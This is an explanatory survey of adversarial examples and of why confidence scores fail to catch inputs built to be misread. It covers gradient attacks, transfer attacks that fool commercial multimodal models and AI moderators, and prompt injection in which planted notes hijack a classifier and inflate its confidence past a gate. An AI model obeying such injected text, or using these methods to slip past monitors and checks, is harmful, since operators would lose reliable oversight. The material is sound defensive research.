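# Detecting confident misreadings of adversarially constructed inputs without an independent check

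## What a confident misreading is and what counts as an independent check

A system makes a confident misreading when it interprets an input wrongly but with high confidence. Some confident misreadings are accidental. They are harder to guard against when someone built the input to cause them. The usual safeguard is to act on high-confidence readings and recheck the rest, but whoever built the input may also have raised the system's confidence in the wrong reading. Researchers have therefore asked whether a system's own signals can reveal such an error without outside evidence.

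The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda used by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then raised or lowered the pixel values slightly, following a rule computed from the classifier itself, and GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the change was too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

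An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or built so that a model misreads it. The method that produced the panda image also worked on handwritten digits, where a larger change made one network misread 89.4% of the altered images, at an average confidence of 97.6%. GoogLeNet, the network that misread the panda, is long obsolete, but the example introduces nearly all the vocabulary needed for the subject.

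### From raw scores to a gate

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each category it knows, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

confidence in category i = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the logit for category i and n is the number of categories. If three categories have logits 3, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the top category's probability is 20.1 out of 23.8, or 84%. Raising only the top logit, from 3 to 6, increases that probability to 99%. Adding 10 to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

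High confidence, then, means that one category on the list scored far above the others, which can happen even when none of them fits the input. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the classifier's average confidence was 91%.

The largest softmax value is the simplest confidence score, that is, a number attached to a reading and meant to be higher when the reading is right. A gate is a rule that accepts readings whose score passes a threshold and defers the rest, usually to a person. Put a gate with a threshold of 90% behind GoogLeNet and the panda shows the trouble at once: the correct reading, at 57.7%, goes to a person for review, and the gibbon goes straight through. (How far confidence matches the share of correct readings on ordinary inputs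 is a separate matter, known as calibration.)

### What the attacker may change and see

An attacker with no limits could swap the panda photograph for one of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the correct label. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list three common distances: the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean distance between the two images, and the largest change to any single pixel. The panda example used the last of these, with ε = 0.007. On CIFAR-10, a widely used set of tiny photographs in ten categories, a common budget is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

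Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats a detector as a classifier that may also refuse to give a label. The detector succeeds on an image if it labels the unaltered image correctly and, for every altered version within the budget ε, either gives the right label or refuses. Refusing the unaltered image counts as an error, since otherwise a detector that refused everything would score perfectly. This standard is demanding because the detector fails on an image if it mislabels even one altered version within the budget, however many others it catches. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a system handles correctly under this worst-case rule.

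Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker can read its parameters (the numbers that training sets) and its gradients, which show how each small change in the input would affect the output. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and see the labels or confidences the model returns. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. An attacker with no access at all can still try a transfer attack, which means building the input against their own model and then using it on the target. This often works because models with different designs and training data tend to misread the same adversarial examples.

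Attackers also differ in what they know about the detector. One may know every parameter of the classifier but not that a detector is in use. Carlini and Wagner call this a zero-knowledge adversary and regard it as the weakest test, one that any detector should pass. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and builds the input to fool both it and the classifier. Much of the optimism in this field has come from tests without an adaptive attacker. NIST notes a history of published defenses that seemed sound against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones.

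### Scoring a detector

Two numbers appear in nearly every study, and both can be computed from a toy set of six images. The classifier reads three ordinary photographs correctly, with confidence 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70, and three adversarial examples wrongly, with confidence 0.93, 0.60 and 0.40. The detector flags any image read with confidence below 0.80.

It flags one of the three ordinary photographs, the one at 0.70, so its false-alarm rate is one third. It catches two of the three adversarial examples. Raising the threshold to 0.95 catches all three but doubles the false-alarm rate to two thirds.

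AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen case of the other. Pairing each ordinary photograph with each adversarial example gives nine pairs. The photograph at 0.98 scores higher than all three adversarial examples, and those at 0.90 and 0.70 score higher than two each, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

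If an attacker rebuilds the three adversarial examples so that each gets a confidence of 0.99, the AUROC drops from 0.78 to 0. The detector catches none of them at either threshold, and the false-alarm rate doesn't change. An AUROC measures performance only on the cases used to compute it, and an attacker chooses half of those cases.

A detector can also raise mostly false alarms when adversarial inputs are rare. Suppose one image in a thousand is adversarial, and a detector catches every one of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%, a common setting. It will raise about fifty false alarms for each adversarial image it catches. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of case is much more common than the other.

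### What makes a reading wrong

By the usual standard, reading a slightly altered photograph of a panda as "gibbon" is a mistake because the original photograph showed a panda. Elsayed and colleagues count a reading as a mistake if it differs from the label that people gave the clean source image, assuming that a small change cannot alter what the picture shows. They deliberately avoid defining a mistake as a departure from human judgement, because that definition would make adversarial examples for people impossible.

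People can be misled too. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, 38 people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. Alterations built to fool a group of classifiers shifted their choices. The effect mostly goes away when people have more time, at least for images built to fool ordinary networks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks on such images fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for superficial cues like colour and for the choice of answers on offer. But networks that have had adversarial training (practice on adversarial examples with their correct labels) can help find small changes that strongly alter what people report seeing, according to *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023).

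This makes some published error counts doubtful. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best CIFAR-10 classifier within a budget of 8/255 and got wrong answers on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label the altered images. The team judged 727 of them invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted the picture. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters chose the same wrong label as the classifier. It is odd to count the classifier's answer as an error when most people also no longer see the original object. However, three raters from the team's own laboratory are weak evidence, and even by their count the original label still fitted the other 1,902 images.

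Some inputs have no source to check a reading against. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures from scratch, each optimized so that two adversarially trained classifiers would confidently disagree about it. Sixty people chose between the two categories. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time, while the targeted classifiers' labels matched it only 49% to 51% of the time. This is partly because two classifiers that always disagree must average 50% between them. But a classifier with human-like categories could have scored about 86%, with the classifiers it was paired against scoring lower, and none of the four did. Agreement among people is the only standard available for pictures like these, and the classifiers did no better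 than chance against it.

The workable convention is therefore to use the source label when the perturbation budget is small and a source exists, and human consensus otherwise. For some images, the two conflict or people disagree, and no detector can be scored unambiguously on those images.

### Who controls the evidence

An independent check is evidence, outside the control of whoever built the input, about how to read that input correctly. Rereading the input is not an independent check, however many times it is done. If GoogLeNet runs on the gibbon file a second time, or a larger model spends an hour on it, the result is another reading of pixels that the attacker set. The new reading may differ from the old, which can be useful, but an attacker who expects a second pass can build the file to cause a misreading on that pass too.

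A second camera pointed at the same animal is a better check, because someone who tampered with the first camera's file does not necessarily control the second's. That advantage disappears if the attacker altered the scene itself. Elsayed and colleagues reproduce another group's adversarial patch, which causes classifiers to label an image "toaster". Both cameras would photograph the patch, and it was optimized to work from multiple viewpoints. Combining different kinds of input, such as images and text, does not guarantee an independent check either, since NIST cites attacks on models that do this in which the attacker alters all the inputs at once.

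To make a digital signature, the sender computes a code from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the message has not changed since it was signed. An attacker without the secret key cannot alter the panda photograph and keep the signature valid. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence of where the file came from, but it is no evidence of what the file shows. If the attacker is the sender, or altered the photograph before it was signed, the signature will still be valid and will not help detect the attack.

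The zookeeper who took the photograph knows that the animal was a panda, whatever the pixels now contain, so her memory is an independent check. A stranger who sees only the file is not an independent check, because the attacker controls all the information he has. He can still read the image well when the attacker is limited to small changes.

In each case, a check is independent if the attacker, with the access they have, could not have changed the evidence. Another attacker might be able to change it, so a check is independent only relative to a stated attacker.

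### Three questions that are easy to run together

Whether an input is unusual, whether someone has tampered with it, and whether the reading is wrong are separate questions, but a detector built to answer one often gets credit for answering another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make this criticism of methods for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. Their example is a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. It may confidently label a photograph of an airplane as one of the two animals if the airplane happens to share whatever features separate cats from dogs. The input is unusual and the reading is wrong, but nobody has tampered with the photograph.

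Tampering is hard to see when the perturbation budget is small. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacking models that take both images and text, tested this with people who knew to look for alterations. They viewed 50 pictures, half of them altered, and picked out 42% of the altered ones at ε = 16 (on the 0–255 scale) and 27.4% at ε = 8. When attacks aren't limited to a small budget, people easily tell the altered images from authentic ones, according to *SCOOTER* (2025), which collected more than 30,000 human ratings of such images.

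*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) gives the clearest case in which the three questions have different answers. Borji reversed the usual attack, changing CIFAR-10 images as heavily as possible while keeping the classifier's original, correct label. The objects became coloured noise, but the classifier still gave the right label every time, with close to 100% confidence. Five people who tried the same images got 85% right before the changes and 8% after the heaviest ones. That is a tiny sample, but the accuracy of a second network, not used in the attack, also fell from 93% to 48.5%.

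These images are unusual and plainly tampered with, but every reading matches the source label. A detector based on confidence flagged none of them, which is correct if the goal is to catch wrong labels but a complete failure if the goal is to catch tampering. A detector based on distance from the training data, measured in the network's internal features, flagged all of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Borji then changed the attack to keep that distance small as well. The distance-based detector flagged none of the new images, and the classifier still gave the original label at least 99% of the time.

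## How an input is built to produce a wrong reading with high confidence

Each pixel in the panda photograph changed very slightly, yet GoogLeNet labeled it as the wrong animal with almost complete confidence. A classifier simple enough to work through by hand shows how this can happen.

### Small changes that add up

Take a classifier that chooses between two categories, A and B. It has 1,000 input features (pixel values, say), multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results to get a single logit, z. A negative logit favours A and a positive one favours B. With only two categories, softmax reduces to

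confidence in B = 1 / [1 + exp(−z)]

Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and an input from category A has a logit of −2. Confidence in B is then 12%, so the classifier is 88% sure of A, which is correct. An attacker can change each feature by at most 0.07. They raise every feature with a positive weight by that amount and lower every feature with a negative one by the same amount. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.007 to the logit, so a thousand changes add 7. The logit is now 5, and the classifier is 99.3% sure of B.

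If a coin toss decides whether each feature goes up or down by 0.07, roughly half the changes raise the logit and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical net movement is 0.007 × √1,000, or about 0.22. Flipping the label takes a movement of 2, about nine times as large, which coin tosses practically never produce. Someone could test a billion random changes of this size and conclude that the reading was stable.

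Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that if n features have weights of average size m, an aimed change within the budget ε moves the logit by ε × m × n. This effect grows in proportion to n, even though no single feature changes by more than ε. The effect of a random change grows only with the square root of n. An aimed change therefore moves the logit about 32 times as far as a random one in this example, and about 390 times as far for a colour image 224 pixels square, which contains 150,528 numbers.

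Real networks aren't this simple, but they have the same gap. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) split CIFAR-10 into two-way problems, such as airplane against cat, and trained a network on each. In the median problem, a small aimed change could flip the label of about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these vulnerable images, up to twice as large as the smallest aimed change they had found. At least one of the 2,000 flipped the label for only 0.17% of the images. At five times the size the figure was 2.6%, and at ten times it was 41%.

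Training on random changes doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with every pixel randomly shifted up or down, and the classifier still misread 86% of their adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97%.

### Gradient attacks

Anyone attacking the linear classifier can read the harmful direction straight off the weights. In a deep network the effect of one pixel depends on the others, but the gradient gives the answer for small changes around the current image. The one-step attack, which produced the panda image, is known as the fast gradient sign method:

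x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the original image and y its correct label. J is the loss, which training is meant to reduce, and it is large when the network gives the correct label little probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases, and the sign function keeps only the plus or minus. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the full ε in the direction that the gradient indicates will raise the loss.

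A single step relies on the gradient staying roughly the same over the whole move. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = clip[xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y))]

The step size is α, and the clip function keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. The usual reference for this attack is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes that version as starting from a random point within ε of the original image instead of from the image itself.

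To get a particular wrong label t, the attacker replaces y with t in the loss and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for t. For most classifiers that loss is −ln(confidence in t), so lowering it raises confidence in the wrong answer. The loss is 0.69 at 50% confidence and 0.01 at 99%, so the attacker can keep lowering it after the label changes to t.

An attacker can also maximize the margin, which is the lead of the wrong category's logit over its nearest rival:

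M = zₜ − (largest logit among the other categories)

With n categories, a margin of M guarantees a confidence in t of at least 1 / [1 + (n − 1) · exp(−M)]. A margin of 7 guarantees 99.2% with ten categories, and a margin of 12 guarantees 99.4% with a thousand.

The attacker can therefore choose how confident the model is in the wrong answer, within the perturbation budget. In the linear example, changing every feature by slightly more than 0.02 flips the label. Passing a gate set at 90% confidence takes a change of 0.042, and passing one set at 99% takes 0.066. A stricter gate helps somewhat because it requires a larger change, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can change every feature by 0.07.

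Causing a particular wrong answer is usually harder than causing any wrong answer. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open models that take images and text and reply in text. They altered each picture so that the output of the vision encoder, the part that turns the picture into numbers for the language model, moved towards its output for a different picture. This required computing gradients only through the encoder. One of the models then described a military tank as an ambulance. With changes limited to 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attack produced the description of a randomly chosen picture between 2% and 41% of the time, depending on the model. When any wrong description would do, it worked at least 93% of the time on every model. These figures are approximate because a small language model judged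 whether descriptions matched.

An attacker doesn't need to start from a real photograph, either. In late 2014 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune drew attention to "fooling images", which are unrecognizable to people but which networks label with high confidence. They produced theirs with an evolutionary search over many generations. Goodfellow and colleagues found a method that needs much less computation: they added one gradient step towards the desired category to random noise. Averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 categories, a single attempt produced at least 50% confidence in the chosen category 75% of the time. It worked every time for frogs and trucks, but only about a quarter of the time for airplanes. A person would reject such an image at a glance, so it is mainly a danger where no person checks the inputs.

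### Why such inputs exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial inputs fool deep networks because the networks are too close to linear, a result of designers choosing near-linear parts to make training easier. Earlier explanations had attributed the errors to extreme non-linearity. The one-step attack is good evidence for the linear explanation, since it treats the network as linear and works. Goodfellow's group also moved an image steadily along the attack direction and found that the logits changed in nearly straight lines.

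Their other evidence comes from a radial basis function network, which is far from linear and responds strongly only to inputs close to a learned prototype. It misread 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Almost any confidence threshold would have caught these errors. But such networks generalize poorly, and the deeper versions they tried were hard to train. The test also used only the one-step attack, so it doesn't show how far a stronger attack could have raised the confidence.

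Deep networks don't have to be nearly linear, because training can reduce the errors that near-linearity causes. After adversarial training, a larger version of the digit classifier misread 17.9% of the one-step examples, down from 89.4%. Its average confidence when it was wrong was still 81.4%.

Sutton and colleagues give more weight to the number of dimensions. They prove that when an input lies near a locally flat boundary between two categories, the chance that a random change carries it across shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added, although a short step straight towards the boundary still crosses it. They extend the argument to curved boundaries and a wide range of data. This explains how a classifier can be accurate and withstand heavy noise but still be easy to attack. It explains less well why the boundary passes so close to pictures that people find clear.

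Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones that people never notice. They call a pattern a non-robust feature if it is predictive on ordinary images but a small change can reverse it. On this view, an attacker who alters an image of a panda so that the classifier labels it a gibbon has added real evidence for "gibbon" that people can't see.

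In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", the researchers slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that a standard classifier read it as some other category, chosen at random, and then relabelled the image with that category. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. A new classifier trained on it got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

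Some visible signal could have leaked into the random version. In a second version, every image from a given class got the same wrong label, so all the cats might be labelled dogs. A classifier that relied on visible shapes would label test cats as dogs and score close to zero, but the new classifier scored 43.7%. It must have learned something from the small alterations that also holds for unaltered photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% on the random one and 33.4% on the second.

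Researchers still disagree about what these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should count as features at all, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people also use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

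Not all adversarial examples depend on such features. Some, which Crawford and colleagues call bugs, exploit a quirk of one particular set of weights. To tell the two kinds apart, they trained four more copies of the same network from different random starting points and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' readings. At a perturbation budget of 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network barely affected the copies, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. The method assumes that the copies learn the same features as the original, which may not hold for every kind of network.

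Crawford and colleagues also designed attacks to avoid affecting the copies, then flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the altered images a little. The original label came back 86% of the time, compared with less than 5% for standard attacks. A system can therefore check itself by changing the image slightly and reading it again, which works well against attacks that use quirks, but a standard attack with a reasonable budget hardly uses them.

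### Attacks on systems the attacker cannot see inside

If separately trained models learn the same brittle features, an input built against one should often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned best from the "mislabelled" images. Transfer attacks depend on these shared features, and in 2026 they worked on large commercial models.

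In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on 24 multimodal models, which take images as well as text. The attack starts with a source picture and an unrelated target picture. It changes the source, within a limit of 16/255, until three freely available stand-in models represent it much as they represent the target. The stand-ins are versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Earlier attacks compared only the stand-ins' final outputs, while this one compares several of their late layers. It also varies the stand-ins at random and penalizes changes that work on only some of them, which should discourage reliance on one model's quirks. The attacker never queries the commercial system while building the image.

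To score an attack, Nie and colleagues asked each system to describe the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives the success rates at three budgets for the six commercial systems they tested.

| System | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 64% | 77.2% |
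| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 63% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53% | 67% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 72% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59% | 71% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25% | 67% | 79.7% |
| Average | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

(The paper's appendix gives the Grok version as 4.1, not 4.3.) Four more commercial systems, tested only at the largest budget, ranged from 62.3% for MiMo V2.5 to 84.7% for GLM-4.6V. The other 14 models ranged from 49.2% to 95.5%. Several of the commercial systems were their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so the results may not carry over to the strongest ones.

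Six commercial systems from different companies all misread the same altered image as a market scene, both when asked to describe it and when asked questions about it. They agreed because one attacker had given them all the same misleading evidence, so their agreement was not the strong confirmation it would normally appear to be.

The attack also got unsafe pictures past models acting as moderators. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it, and for Claude Opus 4.8 the figure fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. Asking these two models to reason for longer did not reliably help.

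The models' descriptions sometimes included signs of the tampering along with much of what the attacker wanted. When the source was a toy fire engine and the target was a group of geese, Gemini described a surreal composite with a duck on top of a toy-like structure. Another model, Seed 2.0, described one altered picture as distorted and glitched.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, added a way to decide which parts of the image to change most. They covered patches of the source image, one after another, and asked a multimodal model about what remained. If covering a patch made a large difference to the model's answers, that patch got a larger share of the changes. The changes again came from open stand-in models, in this case eight. In one version of the attack, an open model answered the questions and the commercial target received no queries. In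 the other, the target answered them, which took 121 queries per image.

Without queries to the target model, the attack succeeded on 93% of 100 image pairs for GPT-5, 81% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With queries, it succeeded on 97%, 85% and 70%. Queries therefore added four to six percentage points, and with 100 pairs per model, a difference that small could be chance.

These rates look similar to those of Nie and colleagues, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted any similarity score of at least 0.3 as a success. At a threshold of 0.5, their higher set of figures falls to 69%, 59% and 31%. The 0.3 threshold is defensible, since three people who judged 300 of the outputs without seeing the scores agreed with the automatic classification 93.7% of the time.

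Even so, the threshold can't fully explain the difference between the two studies. Both tried an older attack, M-Attack, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the same budget. Nie and colleagues recorded a success rate of 42.8%, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy recorded 9%, despite their easier threshold. The rates depend a lot on the set-up and also on the budget. At 8/255, the query-assisted attack succeeded on 82% of pairs for GPT-5 but on no more than 5% for Claude. It is safe to conclude that these attacks often work on commercial systems, but not that any one system has a fixed failure rate.

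Both studies scored what the models wrote, not how confident they were. A model can state flatly that a picture shows a market without assigning that reading a high probability. The studies therefore don't show how well such systems could have flagged these errors with a confidence score.

### Injected text

Injected text can mislead a language model, much as altered pixels can mislead an image classifier. A model that summarizes web pages or handles email receives its user's request and the outside material as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). Whoever wrote the outside material controls part of that sequence. Prompt injection means placing text there to change what the model concludes or does.

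Suppose a company uses a language model to check whether invoices still need approval. A fraudulent supplier adds a line to an invoice saying that the finance director approved it on Monday. The model may report that the invoice needs no further approval. The supplier can add a plausible reference number and a copy of a matching email, and each false detail makes the wrong conclusion look better supported. As in the linear example, many small pieces of evidence all support the conclusion the attacker chose.

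An attacker can't shift a word by 0.07 as they could a pixel, so they have to replace whole tokens. This makes the search clumsier, but gradients can still guide it. Zini and colleagues cite work by Zou and others, who used gradients to find strings of text that, when added to a request, got past language models' safety training. The strings also worked on closed models whose gradients the attackers could not see. Anyone who can write a false sentence into an invoice can carry out that attack without such a search.

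Text also has no obvious equivalent of ε. Changing one word can reverse a document's meaning, while an added paragraph can look ordinary. In practice, the attacker is limited by where they can write and how much. Whether the model has misread anything also depends on the question. "The director approved it on Monday" is a correct answer if the user asks what the invoice says about approval, but it is wrong if the user asks whether the director approved it, and nothing in the invoice can settle that question.

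## Confidence scores as evidence of a correct reading

A confidence score takes almost no extra computation, because the model produces it along with the answer. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared the largest softmax value with a score that checks whether the label stays the same under mild changes to the image, such as slight rotation or blur. Across 201 evaluations, softmax confidence was on average better at detecting ordinary mistakes in every model family. That result doesn't cover inputs that an attacker has built.

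### Calibration is an average

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

P(reading is right | confidence = c) = c, for every value of c

So 90% of the readings with 90% confidence should be right, and 60% of those with 60% confidence. To measure how far a system departs from this, researchers sort its readings into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and compute the expected calibration error:

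ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of readings in bin k, N is the total number of readings, and the sum runs over all bins. Suppose 60 of 100 readings fall in a bin with an average confidence of 95%, and 57 of them are right. Accuracy in that bin is also 95%, so the gap is zero. The other 40 fall in a bin with an average confidence of 70%, but only 26 (65%) are right, so the gap is five points. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5, or two percentage points.

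Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, stresses that calibration is a property of groups of answers, not of any single answer. A system that gave every reading 95% confidence and was right 95% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would be useless for finding the 5% it got wrong.

A confidence threshold set on one group of inputs may not be reliable on another. Brom tested Jev, a commercial "typed decision model" that picks from a list of options supplied by the caller and returns a probability for each. Using English requests, he set a threshold so that at least 95% of the accepted answers would be right. When he applied the same threshold to 51 other language versions, it met that standard in only 8. Ordinary typing errors also caused a threshold set on clean text to miss its standard. None of these tests involved an attack on the system.

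Confidence scores that are well calibrated on ordinary inputs can be badly calibrated on inputs an attacker has altered. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave four decision models 1,440 simple tasks on synthetic web pages. For example, a page might list two numbers, and the model had to click a button to indicate whether the first was larger. The attacker could only write a comment on the page, which asserted either a false answer or a false meaning for one of the numbers. The models' average calibration error was 2.6% on clean pages, 36.7% on pages with a false answer and 36.1% on pages with a false meaning. Raising the confidence threshold did not screen out the attacks, and it sometimes increased the error rate among the answers that still passed.

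On tasks that the models got right without the attacker's comment, adding it lowered the probability of the correct button in 87% to 99% of cases. Detecting that drop requires the clean page for comparison, but a deployed system has only the altered page. These were arithmetic tasks on a single page template, so the exact figures may not carry over to real websites. The researchers also fixed the comments in advance and did not tune them against the models, so a determined attacker could probably do more damage.

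### What high confidence is worth

Calibration on test data can't show how much a high score is worth under attack. A likelihood ratio can, because it separates what the score contributes from how common errors are:

odds of being right, given high confidence = odds of being right beforehand × [P(high confidence | right) / P(high confidence | wrong)]

The fraction in square brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a system reads 95% of ordinary inputs correctly and is highly confident in 90% of its right readings and 20% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then 90/20, or 4.5, so high confidence raises the odds that a reading is right from 19:1 to 85.5:1, or a probability of 98.8%. Out of 1,000 readings, 855 of the 950 right ones and 10 of the 50 wrong ones have high confidence, so a gate that accepts only high-confidence readings lets through 865, of which 10 are wrong.

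Suppose instead that successful attacks make up half of the inputs, that the system reads the other half correctly, and that the attackers have made every wrong reading highly confident. Of 1,000 readings, 450 right ones and all 500 wrong ones pass the gate. The chance that an accepted reading is right is 450 out of 950, or 47%. The likelihood ratio has fallen to 0.9, so high confidence is now slight evidence that the reading is wrong. The 50 readings that the gate sends to a person to check are all correct.

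Most of that damage comes from the attackers' control over confidence. If half of the readings were wrong but, as before, only 20% of the wrong ones had high confidence, 82% of the accepted readings would be right. The attackers also don't need to cause many errors. If only the original 50 readings in 1,000 were wrong, but all 50 had high confidence, 94.5% of accepted readings would be right, slightly less than the 95% the system would get with no gate.

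The operator of such a system can measure the 90% and the 20% accurately on test data, but the 20% applies only to accidental errors. In one case, Kalita and Singh attacked image classifiers by projected gradient descent with a budget of only 2/255, then measured how well low confidence identified the attacked images. The AUROC was 0.37, so an attacked image usually had higher confidence than a clean one.

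### Ranking well and stopping little

Injected text often leaves a model somewhat less confident than it would be on a clean input. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this drop is useful to a gate. They asked five systems to sort news articles into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Three were models reached through a provider's API (gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash), and two were smaller models that the researchers ran themselves. An attacker added text to an article to get it filed under a particular wrong topic, and the researchers counted each success as a hijack.

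In one example, gpt-6-luna classified a sports article as sports with a probability of 1.00. After an attacker added a short note claiming that editors had already filed the article elsewhere, the model classified it as world news with a probability of 0.80. Across five kinds of injected text, low confidence separated hijacked answers from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 on four of the five systems. On the fifth, an open model named open-bosun, the AUROC was 0.55, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

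They then built a gate, using 100 separate clean articles to set the threshold so that at most 5% of clean answers would raise an alarm. The table shows the results for 200 new articles. "Hijacked" is the share of articles on which the attack worked, excluding those the system had already filed under the attacker's topic. "Missed" is the share of those hijacks that the gate let through.

| System | Plain note: hijacked | Plain note: missed | With a claim of certainty: hijacked | With a claim of certainty: missed |
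|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 60% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Kimi-K3 | 27% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The right-hand columns show the results after adding one handwritten sentence to the note, describing the attacker's topic as certain and requesting full probability. The AUROC for these hijacks was still 0.70 to 0.79, well above chance, but the gate stopped almost none of them.

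A detector based on confidence scores can have a fairly high AUROC and still miss every hijacked article when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose a system reads 100 clean articles, 85 with a confidence of 0.99 and 15 with a confidence between 0.50 and 0.75, and reads every hijacked article with a confidence of 0.80. The system is less confident on a hijacked article than on 85 of the 100 clean ones, so the AUROC is 0.85. If the operator flags articles below a threshold and allows at most five false alarms, the threshold has to fall among the 15 lower-confidence clean articles, at 0.60, say. Every hijacked article scores above that and goes undetected. Moving the threshold above 0.80 would catch them all but would also flag 15% of clean articles.

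The AUROC compares a hijack with a typical clean answer, while the gate's threshold depends on the least confident clean answers. In the experiment that produced the table, the threshold was a probability of 0.62 to 0.70, so the hijacked sports article, at 0.80, would have passed.

A model computes its probabilities from the whole input, including the part the attacker wrote, so a sentence about probabilities can change them. Yao and colleagues also tried requesting a particular probability in the note, and the probability that the models gave to the attacker's topic rose with the number requested. Calling the label certain, without requesting anything, increased the share of missed hijacks to between 67% and 92%. The researchers then used the probabilities that each system returned to search 840 combinations of handwritten phrases for the most effective text. On the three API models, the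 search added little to the handwritten sentence, which already worked nearly every time. On open-bosun, the text it found made hijacked answers more confident than clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.20.

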